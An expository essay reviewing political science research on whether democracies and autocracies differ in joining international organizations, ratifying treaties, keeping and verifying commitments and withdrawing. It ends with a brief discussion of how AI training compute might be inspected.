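Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that authoritarian rulers sign to frighten their opponents. A foreign court could imprison a ruler under the convention, but probably only if he loses power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he would lose 20 units if prosecuted and gain 3 from a discouraged opposition. A ruler with a 5 per cent chance of losing power expects to lose 1 unit by signing, so he signs, while a ruler with a 40 per cent chance expects to lose 8 and does not. Opponents who see a signature can therefore infer that the ruler expects to stay in power and will use whatever force that takes.

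A treaty can later be used against the autocrat who ratified it. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, days before he lost the referendum that ended his rule. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London, and the House of Lords relied on the convention when it ruled that he could be extradited for torture. Britain eventually let him return to Chile because of ill health.

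Hollyer and Rosendorff report that authoritarian governments that tortured more in one year were more likely to sign the UN Convention Against Torture in the next. Opposition activity fell in countries that signed and rose in those that did not, and regimes that signed lasted longer. In their theory, the rulers who sign are already secure, so this finding does not show that signing prolongs a regime's life.

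Vreeland treats signing as a concession the opposition has won, whereas Hollyer and Rosendorff treat it as a threat to the opposition. A fall in protest after signing fits a threat better, although an opposition that had won a concession might also go quiet for a while. A better test would compare dictatorships that allow the same number of parties. Hollyer and Rosendorff's explanation predicts that those that torture more would be more likely to sign, while Vreeland's predicts no difference. Both explanations could also be right, but in different countries.

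A simpler explanation is that dictators sign treaties to please Western governments. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010), Beth Simmons, a scholar of international law, and others have replied that Western governments have little reason to reward such obvious insincerity and that there is no evidence they do.

### Joining in order to be believed

Simmons and Allison Danner argue in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) that rulers sometimes accept outside authority because it can punish them. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and its prosecutor can investigate a member state's citizens without that state's permission. A government fighting a civil war may want to bring rebels to negotiate by promising to stop committing atrocities. If its own courts never convict officials, the rebels have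 no reason to believe the promise. Joining the court makes the promise more believable, because breaking it could put the leader on trial.

Simmons and Danner found that two groups of states joined the International Criminal Court most readily: peaceful states whose citizens were unlikely ever to face it, and states with recent civil wars and weak means of holding leaders to account, many of them autocratic. States with recent wars but working courts and elections held back, presumably because they had other ways to make promises to limit violence believable. In the countries least able to make such promises credible, joining was also associated with tentative steps towards less violence.

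*Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (Chapman and Chaudoin, 2013) disputes this. It found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, while non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of violence tended to stay out. Those that did join may have expected the court to prosecute only their enemies. In 2003, Uganda's government asked it to investigate the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group. Burundi left in 2017, after the prosecutor began examining killings under its own government. Some autocrats may join to bind themselves, but the evidence that this is common is weak.

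The best historical evidence for self-binding comes from democracies. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik studied the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights. Around 1950, West European governments were deciding whether individuals could bring complaints against their own governments and whether a court could issue binding judgments. The strongest supporters of compulsory enforcement were new or recently restored democracies, such as Italy, West Germany and France. Britain and several other established democracies opposed it, as did the less democratic governments.

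Moravcsik argues that governments accept outside authority to "lock in" a political system they fear losing. Italian and German leaders had seen dictators come to power and wanted a court that would make that harder in future. British leaders had no such fear, so they saw only drawbacks in the court. The compromise made both individual complaints and the court's jurisdiction optional, and Britain accepted neither until 1966. But support in a negotiation does not guarantee quick membership. France supported the court but did not ratify the convention until 1974.

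An autocrat who means to stay in power has the opposite interest from these new democracies, because he is the kind of ruler they wanted the court to restrain. The established democracies' position is almost as discouraging for a global authority, because they refused to let outsiders overrule them even though they already had free elections and independent judges.

### The international law that autocracies prefer

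Autocracies can use international law to their advantage. Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, uses the term "authoritarian international law" for rules and practices that help authoritarian governments survive and extend their reach. In *Democracies and International Law* (2021), he argues that such governments favour sovereignty, non-interference and cooperation on security, and are less willing to give power to independent courts. *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance*, a University of Washington dissertation, similarly argues that they use international law strategically rather than simply resisting it.

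Some of this law is quite demanding, since governments may agree to share police files, extradite suspects and refuse refuge to one another's opponents. If a government honours such a treaty by sending a dissident back to be tortured, it violates another treaty. Cottiero and Haggard note that regional organizations in Central Asia, the Middle East and Africa have taken to labelling opponents as terrorists, which makes such cooperation easier to defend.

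This law usually lacks a judge who can rule against a member government. *Regime-type composition of an intergovernmental organization and dispute settlement mechanisms* (Bae and Moon, 2025) examines organizations between 1950 and 2019 and argues that those made up mostly of authoritarian states have little incentive to create or maintain strong procedures for settling disputes. The fate of SADC's court fits this argument, although SADC also has democratic members.

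Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance* (2026) adds that autocracies like informal groups such as BRICS and the G20, where weak rules and consensus decisions let them promote non-interference without a vote. This is compatible with Tallberg and Vikberg's finding that few informal organizations have only autocratic members, since BRICS and the G20 both include democracies. An autocracy may well value an informal group that includes democracies because the group cannot bind it.

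### How much authority these motives can explain

The wish to stay in power can explain why autocracies join bodies that share information, especially about members' opponents, or that send money and troops when a government asks for them. It rarely explains why they would accept inspection, since they join partly to avoid scrutiny. Autocracies might let one another inspect technical matters such as laboratory safety, because an inspector from a fellow autocracy is unlikely to publicize what he learns about political prisoners, but such inspections would do little to reassure democracies.

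The research on torture explains why a ruler might sign a treaty with inspection, but only if the inspection is weak. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's account, a secure ruler risks little by signing because he would face the consequences only if he lost power. Inspectors who could enter a prison or a laboratory next month would harm his interests while he is still in office. In Vreeland's account, signing is a small concession, and effective inspection would make it a larger one. A treaty with stronger inspection would therefore probably attract fewer autocracies, but joining it would be better evidence of a government's intentions.

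Sorting by regime type affects which partners a state chooses more than how much authority it accepts, although Tallberg and Vikberg found it slightly stronger in organizations with binding treaties. Sorting works against a global authority, which would need both democracies and autocracies. However, Tallberg and Vikberg's evidence on joining covers only regional organizations, and a state could not choose among several organizations if there were only one global body.

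Of the reasons autocracies join international bodies, self-binding can explain why they would accept the strongest ones. No member government can veto a prosecution at the International Criminal Court, so in its narrow field the court comes close to an agency that decides by majority. A ruler might accept similar authority over a dangerous technology if he badly needed rivals to believe he was not developing it. Without having to hold elections, he would give up secrecy and some freedom of action in return for the rivals' restraint.

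None of these motives gives a ruler who intends to stay in power a reason to join an elected authority. Dictators' clubs help their members survive or avoid free elections, and a government can make a credible promise about weapons without holding them. An autocracy is most likely to join during a transition, when it is already ceasing to be an autocracy. The new leaders then fear a coup and the old ones fear revenge, so both may want an outside power to hold the other side to its promises.

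## How much regime type changes what states join and sign

Throughout the past two centuries, the average democracy has belonged to more international organizations than the average autocracy. The gap widened after 1945 and has narrowed slightly in recent years. Autocrats have reasons both to refuse outside authority and to join international bodies. These averages alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to regime type.

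The broadest study, by Fairley and colleagues, covers every formal international organization from 1816 to 2023. They count only full memberships, not observers or associates. By that count, the average state belonged to 68 organizations in 2023.

### Comparing each country with itself

Democracies tend to be richer than autocracies, and richer states may join more organizations whatever their regime. Fairley and colleagues address this by controlling for wealth and using fixed effects. A country fixed effect gives each country its own baseline number of memberships, so the analysis compares a country's more democratic years with its less democratic ones. Features that never change, such as location, cannot distort the result. A region-year fixed effect removes anything that affects a whole region in a given year. If every African state joins a new African organization in the same year, for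 example, none of them gains memberships relative to the others. The analysis therefore tests whether a country that became more democratic also gained more memberships than other countries in its region.

The estimate shrinks as the model takes more into account.

| What the model accounts for | Extra memberships per 0.1 rise in democracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 6.22 |
| Wealth, size of economy, military disputes and major-power status | 3.43 |
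| These and each country's fixed features | 2.72 |
| These and worldwide trends | 1.01 |
| These, with separate trends for each region | 0.96 |

On the most cautious estimate, a rise of 0.1 on V-Dem's index is associated with about one more membership, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 1.4. A country that rose from 0.2 to 0.8, a large move from autocracy to democracy, would have about six more. The association in the last row is less than a fifth of the raw one. Much of the drop comes from accounting for worldwide trends, because democracy and international organizations spread in the same decades.

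The data on military disputes end in 2014, so all the figures below the first row leave out most of the past decade, when several democracies turned against international bodies.

### Two periods account for most of the link

To see whether the link changed over time, Fairley and colleagues repeated the analysis for every overlapping 11-year window from 1816–1826 to 2013–2023. They found a strong link briefly just after the Second World War and again from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, when it was weaker but lasted longer. Most other windows show no clear link. Before the war, only one window shows a clear positive link, and in the 1870s the relationship was negative.

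This does not prove that democracy made no difference at other times. Few countries' scores change much in 11 years, so a modest effect is hard to detect in a single window. When Fairley and colleagues leave out both strong periods, the overall estimate falls only from 0.96 to 0.62. That could mean a smaller link exists in other years, but it could also reflect changes that happened in the years they removed. A country that became democratic and joined ten organizations in the 1980s still has more memberships in 2005 than it had in 1965, so those changes can still affect the estimate when the 1980s are left out.

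After the Second World War, democratizing countries mostly founded new organizations with other democracies. The United Nations and NATO both date from these years. Between 1970 and 1990, democratizing countries mostly joined existing organizations. Autocracies caught up later, and Fairley and colleagues describe them as latecomers to international cooperation rather than abstainers.

Elections and legislatures work much the same way from decade to decade, so they cannot by themselves explain a link that appears in some decades and not others. In both periods, powerful democracies were building or enlarging organizations and wanted members. A global authority proposed in the 2020s, with democracy in decline, could not count on a similar push for members.

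### The 20 per cent figure

*Democratization and International Organizations* (Mansfield and Pevehouse 2006), an earlier study, gives a more favourable picture of democracies. On its scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), moving from −7 to 7 raised the number of organizations a state joined in a given year by nearly 20 per cent. An autocracy that joined ten organizations in a decade would have joined about twelve as a democracy, a far smaller change than a 20 per cent rise in its total memberships.

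Other characteristics mattered more. Major powers joined organizations more than 40 per cent faster than weaker states, and formerly communist states joined about 80 per cent faster than others. Countries in transition to democracy joined over 50 per cent faster than stable autocracies and over 10 per cent faster than stable democracies. The longer a country had been democratic, the more slowly it joined.

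Mansfield and Pevehouse attribute the burst of joining to the same motive Moravcsik found in postwar Europe, the wish to lock in a new democracy. Citizens and investors cannot tell whether a new government will keep its reforms or cancel the next election, and membership in an organization that can punish backsliding gives them some reassurance. The European Community, for example, suspended Greece's associate membership after the military seized power in 1967. This motive also helps explain why democratizing states preferred organizations with democratic members.

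Their data cover 1965 to 2000, which includes all of the later period in which Fairley and colleagues found a strong link, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. But even for these years the result depends on the method. According to Fairley and colleagues, Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen used the same data in 2018 and found that democratizing states were more likely to form organizations but no more likely to join them. They also found that established democracies were no more likely to do either.

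### Trade agreements and what voters can see

Joining an organization may commit a state to very little, whereas a trade agreement obliges it to lower specific barriers. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) argue in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* that elections give leaders a reason to accept such obligations.

In their model, every leader would like high tariffs, which bring in revenue and please protected industries. Voters want lower ones, but they see only prices, which also rise and fall with world markets. They may therefore vote a leader out over a price rise he did not cause. A trade agreement protects him, because other members will complain publicly if he raises tariffs above the agreed level. If nobody complains, voters can conclude that he is not to blame.

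The leader's chance of keeping office in this model is

σφ + (1 − σ),

where φ is the chance that voters support him and σ measures how far the election decides his fate. In a pure democracy σ is 1, and in a pure autocracy it is 0. Suppose that φ is 0.7 without an agreement and 1 with an agreement that he keeps. In a pure democracy, signing raises his chance of staying in office from 70 to 100 per cent. Where σ is 0.1, it raises it only from 97 to 100 per cent. If both leaders give up the same income from tariffs, the elected one has a much better reason to sign.

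Mansfield and colleagues used data on pairs of states from 1951 to 1992 to estimate the yearly chance that a pair would enter a preferential trade agreement together. Among pairs that had no alliance or colonial tie and did not both belong to the main world trade agreement, the chance was 0.57 per cent for two full democracies, 0.28 per cent for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13 per cent for two autocracies. These estimates account for economic size, distance, existing trade and several other factors. The difference remained when the researchers also accounted for centrally planned economies, which were all autocracies and seldom joined such agreements.

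By their estimates, changing one state in a pair from a full autocracy to a full democracy roughly doubles the odds of a trade agreement between them. An alliance between the two has about the same effect. Regime type therefore has a substantial but not overwhelming influence on trade agreements.

This explanation may not carry over to global authority. Mansfield and colleagues assume that voters want lower tariffs than their leader does, and say their model does not cover voters who are more protectionist. If voters want less global authority than their leader does, signing would not help him stay in office. Voters also see food prices every week but would not notice that a pandemic had been prevented, so a leader is less likely to need an outside body to clear him of blame, unless an accident has already frightened the public.

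### Fewer people to persuade at home

Elections and legislatures can also make agreement harder. Garriga (2009), in *Regime Type and Bilateral Treaty Formalization*, found that pairs of autocracies were more likely than other pairs of states to conclude bilateral treaties.

She explains this with win-sets. A state's win-set is the range of agreements it would accept, and two states can sign a treaty only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose two governments are negotiating how many inspections a year each must allow. One leader would accept any number from 2 to 10, and the other any number from 0 to 4, so they could settle on 2, 3 or 4. Now suppose the second leader also needs the approval of a legislature that will accept no more than 1. The overlap disappears, although both leaders still want a treaty. Autocrats usually need fewer people's approval, so their win-sets should be wider and overlap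 more often.

The argument assumes that democratic and autocratic leaders would accept similar ranges of agreements. A legislature can only narrow the range its leader would accept, but a leader without that constraint may still find no agreement acceptable. An autocrat, for example, would probably reject any version of a freely elected world assembly. Wide win-sets should therefore make autocrats easy partners only on subjects that do not threaten their hold on power.

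Garriga's result seems to contradict the one on trade agreements, but she studies treaties between two states, whereas many preferential trade agreements have several members. Some bilateral treaties are also more useful to autocrats. A treaty that lets foreign investors take disputes to outside arbitrators reassures investors who distrust an autocrat's courts, and a country with trusted courts needs that reassurance less.

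Autocracies also differ from one another. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, found little or no difference between democracies and most types of autocracy in reaching treaties. This does not fit a general rule that autocracies either avoid treaties or prefer them.

### Bargaining at the World Trade Organization

Even on trade, democracies may cooperate more only when their industries gain from it. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, examined 1,567 documents that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) submitted during the Doha Round, a long negotiation that failed. They counted two members as cooperating when both put their names to the same proposal or statement. For each pair and year between 2000 and 2011, they estimated whether the two cooperated at all and, if so, how often.

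Among pairs of states that traded little, regime type made no clear difference. The chance that two autocracies submitted something together was around 20 per cent, against around 15 per cent for pairs with at least one democracy, and the gap could be due to chance. The figure rose with trade for the other pairs but not for two autocracies, reaching almost 80 per cent for two democracies and almost 50 per cent for a democracy and an autocracy at the highest levels of trade.

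Few pairs of autocracies trade heavily, so the comparison at high levels of trade is uncertain. Nine in ten autocratic pairs traded less than 150 million dollars a year, while one in ten democratic pairs traded more than 1.3 billion. Some of the estimates for autocratic pairs fall as trade grows, and Tarlea and Weiler think this may be because a few large autocracies can negotiate alone.

They also found some differences among autocracies. A pair of party-run regimes had about a 40 per cent chance of submitting something together, while a pair of military regimes had a chance of less than 10 per cent. This only weakly supports the idea that party regimes are easier partners than other autocracies, because the gap in how often pairs worked together largely disappears among those that cooperated at all.

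Tarlea and Weiler suggest that exporting industries explain the pattern, because they lobby for cooperation with the countries they sell to and can influence a democratic government more easily than an autocratic one. Tarlea and Weiler do not measure lobbying, so this remains a guess. If it is right, democracies will not necessarily be more willing to accept limits on dangerous technology, because no industry makes its money by preventing pandemics, while laboratories and AI companies have money at stake in the rules and can lobby against them.

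A joint proposal also shows only that two governments wanted something similar, not that either gave anything up. Members of every regime type cooperated much less on agriculture and industrial tariffs, where much was at stake.

### Environmental promises and environmental results

Environmental agreements are more like agreements on existential risk than trade agreements are, because a state can benefit from other states' efforts without joining. In *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (2002), Eric Neumayer found that democracies signed and ratified more multilateral environmental agreements, belonged to more environmental organizations, and protected a larger share of their land.

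Most of these measures record what governments promised or announced. Only the protected land reflects something they did, and it shows little about pollution or how many species survive. A government may also sign an agreement because it already meets the terms, in which case signing doesn't change its behavior.

In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied climate policy in 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies made stronger political commitments to limiting climate change, but it was unclear whether democracies did better at cutting emissions, as Tarlea and Weiler also note.

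Democracy may show no effect on emissions because elected leaders promise action that voters like, then do little because voters dislike the cost. Factors that governments don't control in the short run could also hide an effect. Emissions fell steeply in Russia and Ukraine in the 1990s because industry collapsed, and a study that starts in 1990 could mistake this for the result of climate policy. The evidence therefore supports a link between democracy and environmental promises, but leaves open whether democracies reduce shared dangers more than autocracies do.

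### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. A study of 1965 to 2000 covers a period when many countries became democratic and the organizations they wanted to join were expanding. A study that starts in 1816 includes long stretches with few organizations and few democracies. Both choices are valid, but the longer period is a better guide to whether democracy has the same effect everywhere.

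Changes in alliances are another problem. Fairley and colleagues control for wealth but not for alliances, and country fixed effects cannot remove the influence of an alliance that changes at the same time as the regime. Poland held competitive elections in 1989, left the Soviet alliance in 1991 and joined NATO in 1999, so the memberships it gained could reflect its new democracy, its change of alliance, or both. Comparing Poland with its neighbours does not separate the two, because the neighbours that democratized most also tended to turn to the West. The work on trade agreements does control for alliances and still finds a clear effect of democracy, so alliances are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

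Membership counts also don't measure how much authority a state has accepted. Joining an association of rubber producers counts the same as joining the European Union. An autocracy with 60 memberships might have handed over no decisions, while a democracy with 50 might have accepted a court that can overrule its parliament.

Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, found that the mix of democracies and autocracies in an organization is related to its design in general-purpose organizations, which deal with many subjects, but found no such relationship in task-specific ones. They argue that general-purpose bodies give democracies and autocracies more reason to want different rules. This is mildly encouraging for a body that deals only with laboratories or reactors, but discouraging for an elected authority with many powers, where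 those differences would matter most.

### What no study has measured

No elected global authority has ever existed, so none of these studies directly measures whether an autocracy would accept one. The nearest regional example, the European Union, requires its members to be democracies. Its membership therefore cannot show how many autocracies would have accepted its parliament if they could have kept their own systems of government.

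Existing agreements are also a biased sample of those that governments could have made. Diplomats rarely spend years drafting a treaty that is certain to be rejected by a government whose participation it needs. They remove the clauses that government objects to or never propose them. If autocracies and democracies sign the treaty at similar rates, this may only show that the drafters left out whatever autocracies could not accept.

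The same bias affects the record of democracies, since drafters also remove terms that the United States Senate would reject. Signing rates could therefore make both democracies and autocracies look more willing to accept authority than they are. To find the limits of what a government will accept, researchers would need to know which terms it refused during negotiations, which counts of memberships and signed treaties do not show.

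## Whether promises can be believed and checked

A treaty helps the states that sign it only if each believes the others will keep it. A government that stops a dangerous line of research while a rival secretly continues has weakened itself and made the world little safer. The government may trust the rival's leader because breaking his word would hurt him politically at home, or because outsiders would catch him. The less it expects him to suffer at home, the more inspection it needs.

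### The case for trusting democracies

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known reason to trust democracies more, in an argument about threats. A leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and people at home may punish him for it. Fearon called this punishment audience costs. It makes threats more believable because it gives leaders more reason not to bluff. According to *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008), Fearon accepted that some autocrats could face these costs, but he expected them to be higher in democracies, where leaders cannot control the punishment.

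The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would gain 5 units by breaking a limit on a weapon and that office is worth 20 units to him. He keeps the promise if breaking it would give him more than a 25 per cent chance of losing office. An elected leader can do little to reduce that chance, but a dictator who controls the police may be able to bring it close to zero, and foreign governments know this.

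Legislatures and courts give foreigners another reason to trust a country's promises. As Fairley and colleagues summarize the argument, commitments are more binding where several centres of power share control. A leader who needs a legislature's consent to change the laws that implement a treaty cannot reverse them quickly, and courts can hold the leader to those laws in the meantime.

Open debate may also make promises easier to believe. Kenneth Schultz, another political scientist, pointed out that an opposition party seeking office gains by attacking a foolish threat. If it backs the government instead, foreigners can infer that the threat is serious. By the same logic, a treaty that both main parties defend will probably survive the next election, and foreign governments can learn from the newspapers whether both parties defend it.

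### Autocrats who answer to their colleagues

Jessica Weeks objects that few autocrats resemble Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il. Most depend on powerful insiders, who can sometimes remove them. She argues that leaders can face audience costs without elections or a free press, but only under three conditions. Some group at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, that group must think worse of a leader who backs down from a threat than of one who never made it, and foreigners must be able to see the danger he is in.

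Officials who want to remove an autocrat have most difficulty acting together. An official who joins a failed plot goes to prison, so each joins only if he expects enough others to join, and he cannot safely ask them if the leader's spies are listening. Soviet officials managed to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The KGB, the secret police, did not answer to him alone, so the plotters could win it over before he learned of the plan. Nearly all top officials kept their posts after his fall. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Hussein's officials had much less chance of removing him, because he controlled the intelligence services and had filled high offices with relatives and associates who would probably have fallen with him.

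Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or an attack responded with military action, on the theory that targets resist less when they think the challenger is serious. Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a whole, as earlier studies had found, but most of this advantage disappeared when she separated autocracies by type. For a typical dispute, she estimated about a 27 per cent chance that the target would resist a stable democracy, a single-party regime or a monarchy in which the royal family can replace the king. The estimate was 37 per cent for military regimes, 44 per cent for new democracies, and 48 per cent for personalist regimes, in which one man controls appointments and the security forces. Autocracies' scores on a standard scale of democracy did not explain the differences among them.

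This is good evidence that some autocrats are more believable than others, but weaker evidence about treaties. Many of the disputes involved force, with or without a public threat, and a target may hold back for reasons unrelated to the challenger's sincerity. Weeks names treaty promises as a subject for later research. Chyzh, who studied treaties, also suspects that the apparent advantage of democracies came from lumping different autocracies together.

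Audience costs protect a promise only if the audience learns that the leader broke it and disapproves. The second condition is more of a problem for treaties than for threats. A politburo may despise a leader who bluffs and loses but be delighted with one who secretly builds a forbidden weapon, and voters might be too. A free press helps the audience learn of broken promises, which is probably the most useful feature of democracy here.

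Hyde and Saunders (2020) argue in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* that regime type matters even though democratic and autocratic leaders can face similar constraints. In their account, institutions give every government a default level of constraint, generally higher in democracies, which its leader can raise or lower. China shows how far a leader can lower it. The country abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since purged many senior officials and officers. A foreign government that relied on China's party elite to restrain the country's leader would have to consider whether the elite is still able to do so.

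American presidents loosen the constraints on them when they make international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Such agreements are easier to conclude, but the next president can also leave them without going through the legislature.

### Keeping, cheating and leaving

There is little direct evidence on whether autocracies break more agreements than democracies do. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes an experiment designed to provide some. About 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, including democracies and autocracies, see invented treaties that differ in subject, values, enforcement and how well other states comply. The researchers then measure how strongly the officials favour complying.

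The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect the gap to narrow for technical treaties that respect states' autonomy and that most other autocracies comply with. A narrower gap would be encouraging for a rule about laboratories, but it is only a prediction so far. Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) listed the study as work in progress in January, with an analysis plan available but no results. Even good results would show only what officials prefer, and in an autocracy the ruler may decide otherwise.

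Kovac, Dothan and Spruk (2026) are more pessimistic. In their conference paper *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, they argue that democracies tend to comply with international law when dealing with one another, but that compliance is much less likely when either side is an autocracy. If they are right, the fact that the United States is a democracy would do little to improve compliance with an agreement between it and China. Voters may add to the problem. Schmid, writing for Democracy Without Borders, reports that when an agreement runs into trouble, citizens of democracies judge an autocratic partner more harshly than a democratic one for the same behaviour.

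Open withdrawal is easier to count than cheating. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) found 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when they were losing power, since a declining state has more bargaining power now than it will later. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal. About 90 per cent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that left came back.

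Fairley and colleagues found no correlation between a state's level of democracy and withdrawal in their own data, and they report that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found none either.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, studied 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. They found that states were more likely to leave organizations where other members could outvote them or where an independent staff carried out some of the tasks. The effect was stronger for democracies, particularly in organizations with mostly autocratic members. They attribute this to audience costs, since voters blame an elected government for decisions it could not block, while an autocrat can more easily ignore complaints. The accountability that is supposed to make democratic promises believable may therefore also lead democracies to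 leave a global authority.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, whose data include about twice as many withdrawals, report testing for a link between an organization's authority and withdrawal in several ways and finding none. Withdrawals are so rare that the result may depend on the years studied and on how researchers measure authority. It would be unwise to assume either that democracies can be relied on to stay in a strong body or that they are especially likely to leave one.

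Withdrawal figures also count a state as loyal if it stays in a treaty but violates it, as the Soviet Union did by running a secret biological weapons programme. Nor do they show whether a state left because the other members had already shut it out. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups. Good Authority, a political science website, counts 101 suspensions from international organizations between 1939 and 2022, almost 70 per cent of them for political backsliding such as coups or serious election irregularities.

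### What an American election can undo

The United States joined the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year.

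In this case the democracy, the United States, left while the autocracy, Iran, was still complying. Democracy had not made American intentions more lasting, but open debate had made them easier to read, much as Schultz's theory suggests. The senators had warned Iran in their letter that the promise might not outlast the president who made it.

US participation in other agreements and organizations has changed with each change of party. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It announced in 2020 that it would leave the World Health Organization, cancelled the withdrawal in 2021 before it took effect, and left in January 2026. It has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organization, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

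In January 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented but note that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations the United States belongs to. The list omits the United Nations and the World Bank, where the country has a veto or the largest share of votes. This pattern suggests that the United States would be less likely to stay in an authority that gave it no such privilege.

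Senate approval gives a treaty limited protection against withdrawal by a later president. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking Congress. Legislators can restrict withdrawal by law. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no president has yet tested it.

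Countries that leave international organizations also face penalties. In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that after a country left, firms that rate political risk were more likely to downgrade it, other states were less likely to sign treaties with it, and it was less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. These penalties matter less to the United States, which has a permanent seat and the world's largest economy.

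For an autocrat, limits on AI that take ten years to bring benefits are a bad deal if a democracy's promise to observe them may last only four. Autocracies' promises are open to the same doubt, since a new ruler may repudiate his predecessor's agreements. Rulers change less often in autocracies, but nobody knows when the next change will come.

### Open enough to check, closed enough to be safe

States that do not trust one another have to rely more on inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of monitoring explains why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an arms race costs both sides money and leaves neither safer. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack, and often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

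An example with invented numbers shows how the need for military secrecy can prevent an agreement that both states want. A state has ten secret military sites and might hide a forbidden weapon at any one of them. Inspectors who visit six sites have a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and the rival will accept nothing lower. But each visit reveals a site's location to the rival, and the state thinks it could survive a surprise attack only if at least five sites stayed secret. It will therefore allow at most five visits, so the two states cannot agree. An instrument that showed whether a site held the weapon, without revealing its location or other contents, would solve the problem.

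Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

The clearest example is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had to convince the United Nations that he had given up his weapons of mass destruction, but giving inspectors access to his palaces and security offices could also help a foreign power kill him. In 1999 American officials admitted that their spies had worked under cover of the UN inspection teams. Russia made a similar complaint in 2023, when it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin objected that the Americans wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had just attacked, and he said the West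 had helped with the attacks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* dates the suspension of the treaty's transparency measures to a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

Closed societies probably make the trade-off worse. Foreigners already know a good deal about an open country from its budgets, company accounts, court cases and journalists, so inspectors need to see less, and what they do see adds less to an enemy's knowledge. In the example, a closed state's rival might insist on eight visits instead of six, while the state would allow only three instead of five. A personalist ruler has a further difficulty, because the secrets that protect his country are mixed up with those that protect him from his own generals.

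But how closed a government is does not always determine whether its promises can be checked. An autocrat can order a laboratory to admit inspectors, whereas a company in a democracy can challenge an inspection in court. Democracies also protect military secrets. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Domestic politics can also change what a country is willing to reveal. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's latest book, the uncertainty that comes with a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile sites only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

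Detecting violations is also of little use if no one acts on them. NIPP (2026), an American defence research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is slow to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped. The United States has also left many agreements, but both can be true, since a government may overlook cheating by a rival whose cooperation it wants and leave another agreement because its voters dislike it.

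### What inspectors could check about AI

AI at first seems impossible to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to control when the two uses look alike and the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look more closely, and they see more secrets as a result. The same chips can train a customer-service program or a system that designs weapons, and the same building may serve banks and a defence ministry.

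However, training the largest AI models takes a great deal of equipment, which is easier to find than software. Some laws have used a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations as a threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice, so a run of that size would occupy 30,000 of them for a little over three months. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, and satellites can often spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that this requires. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years for the same run.

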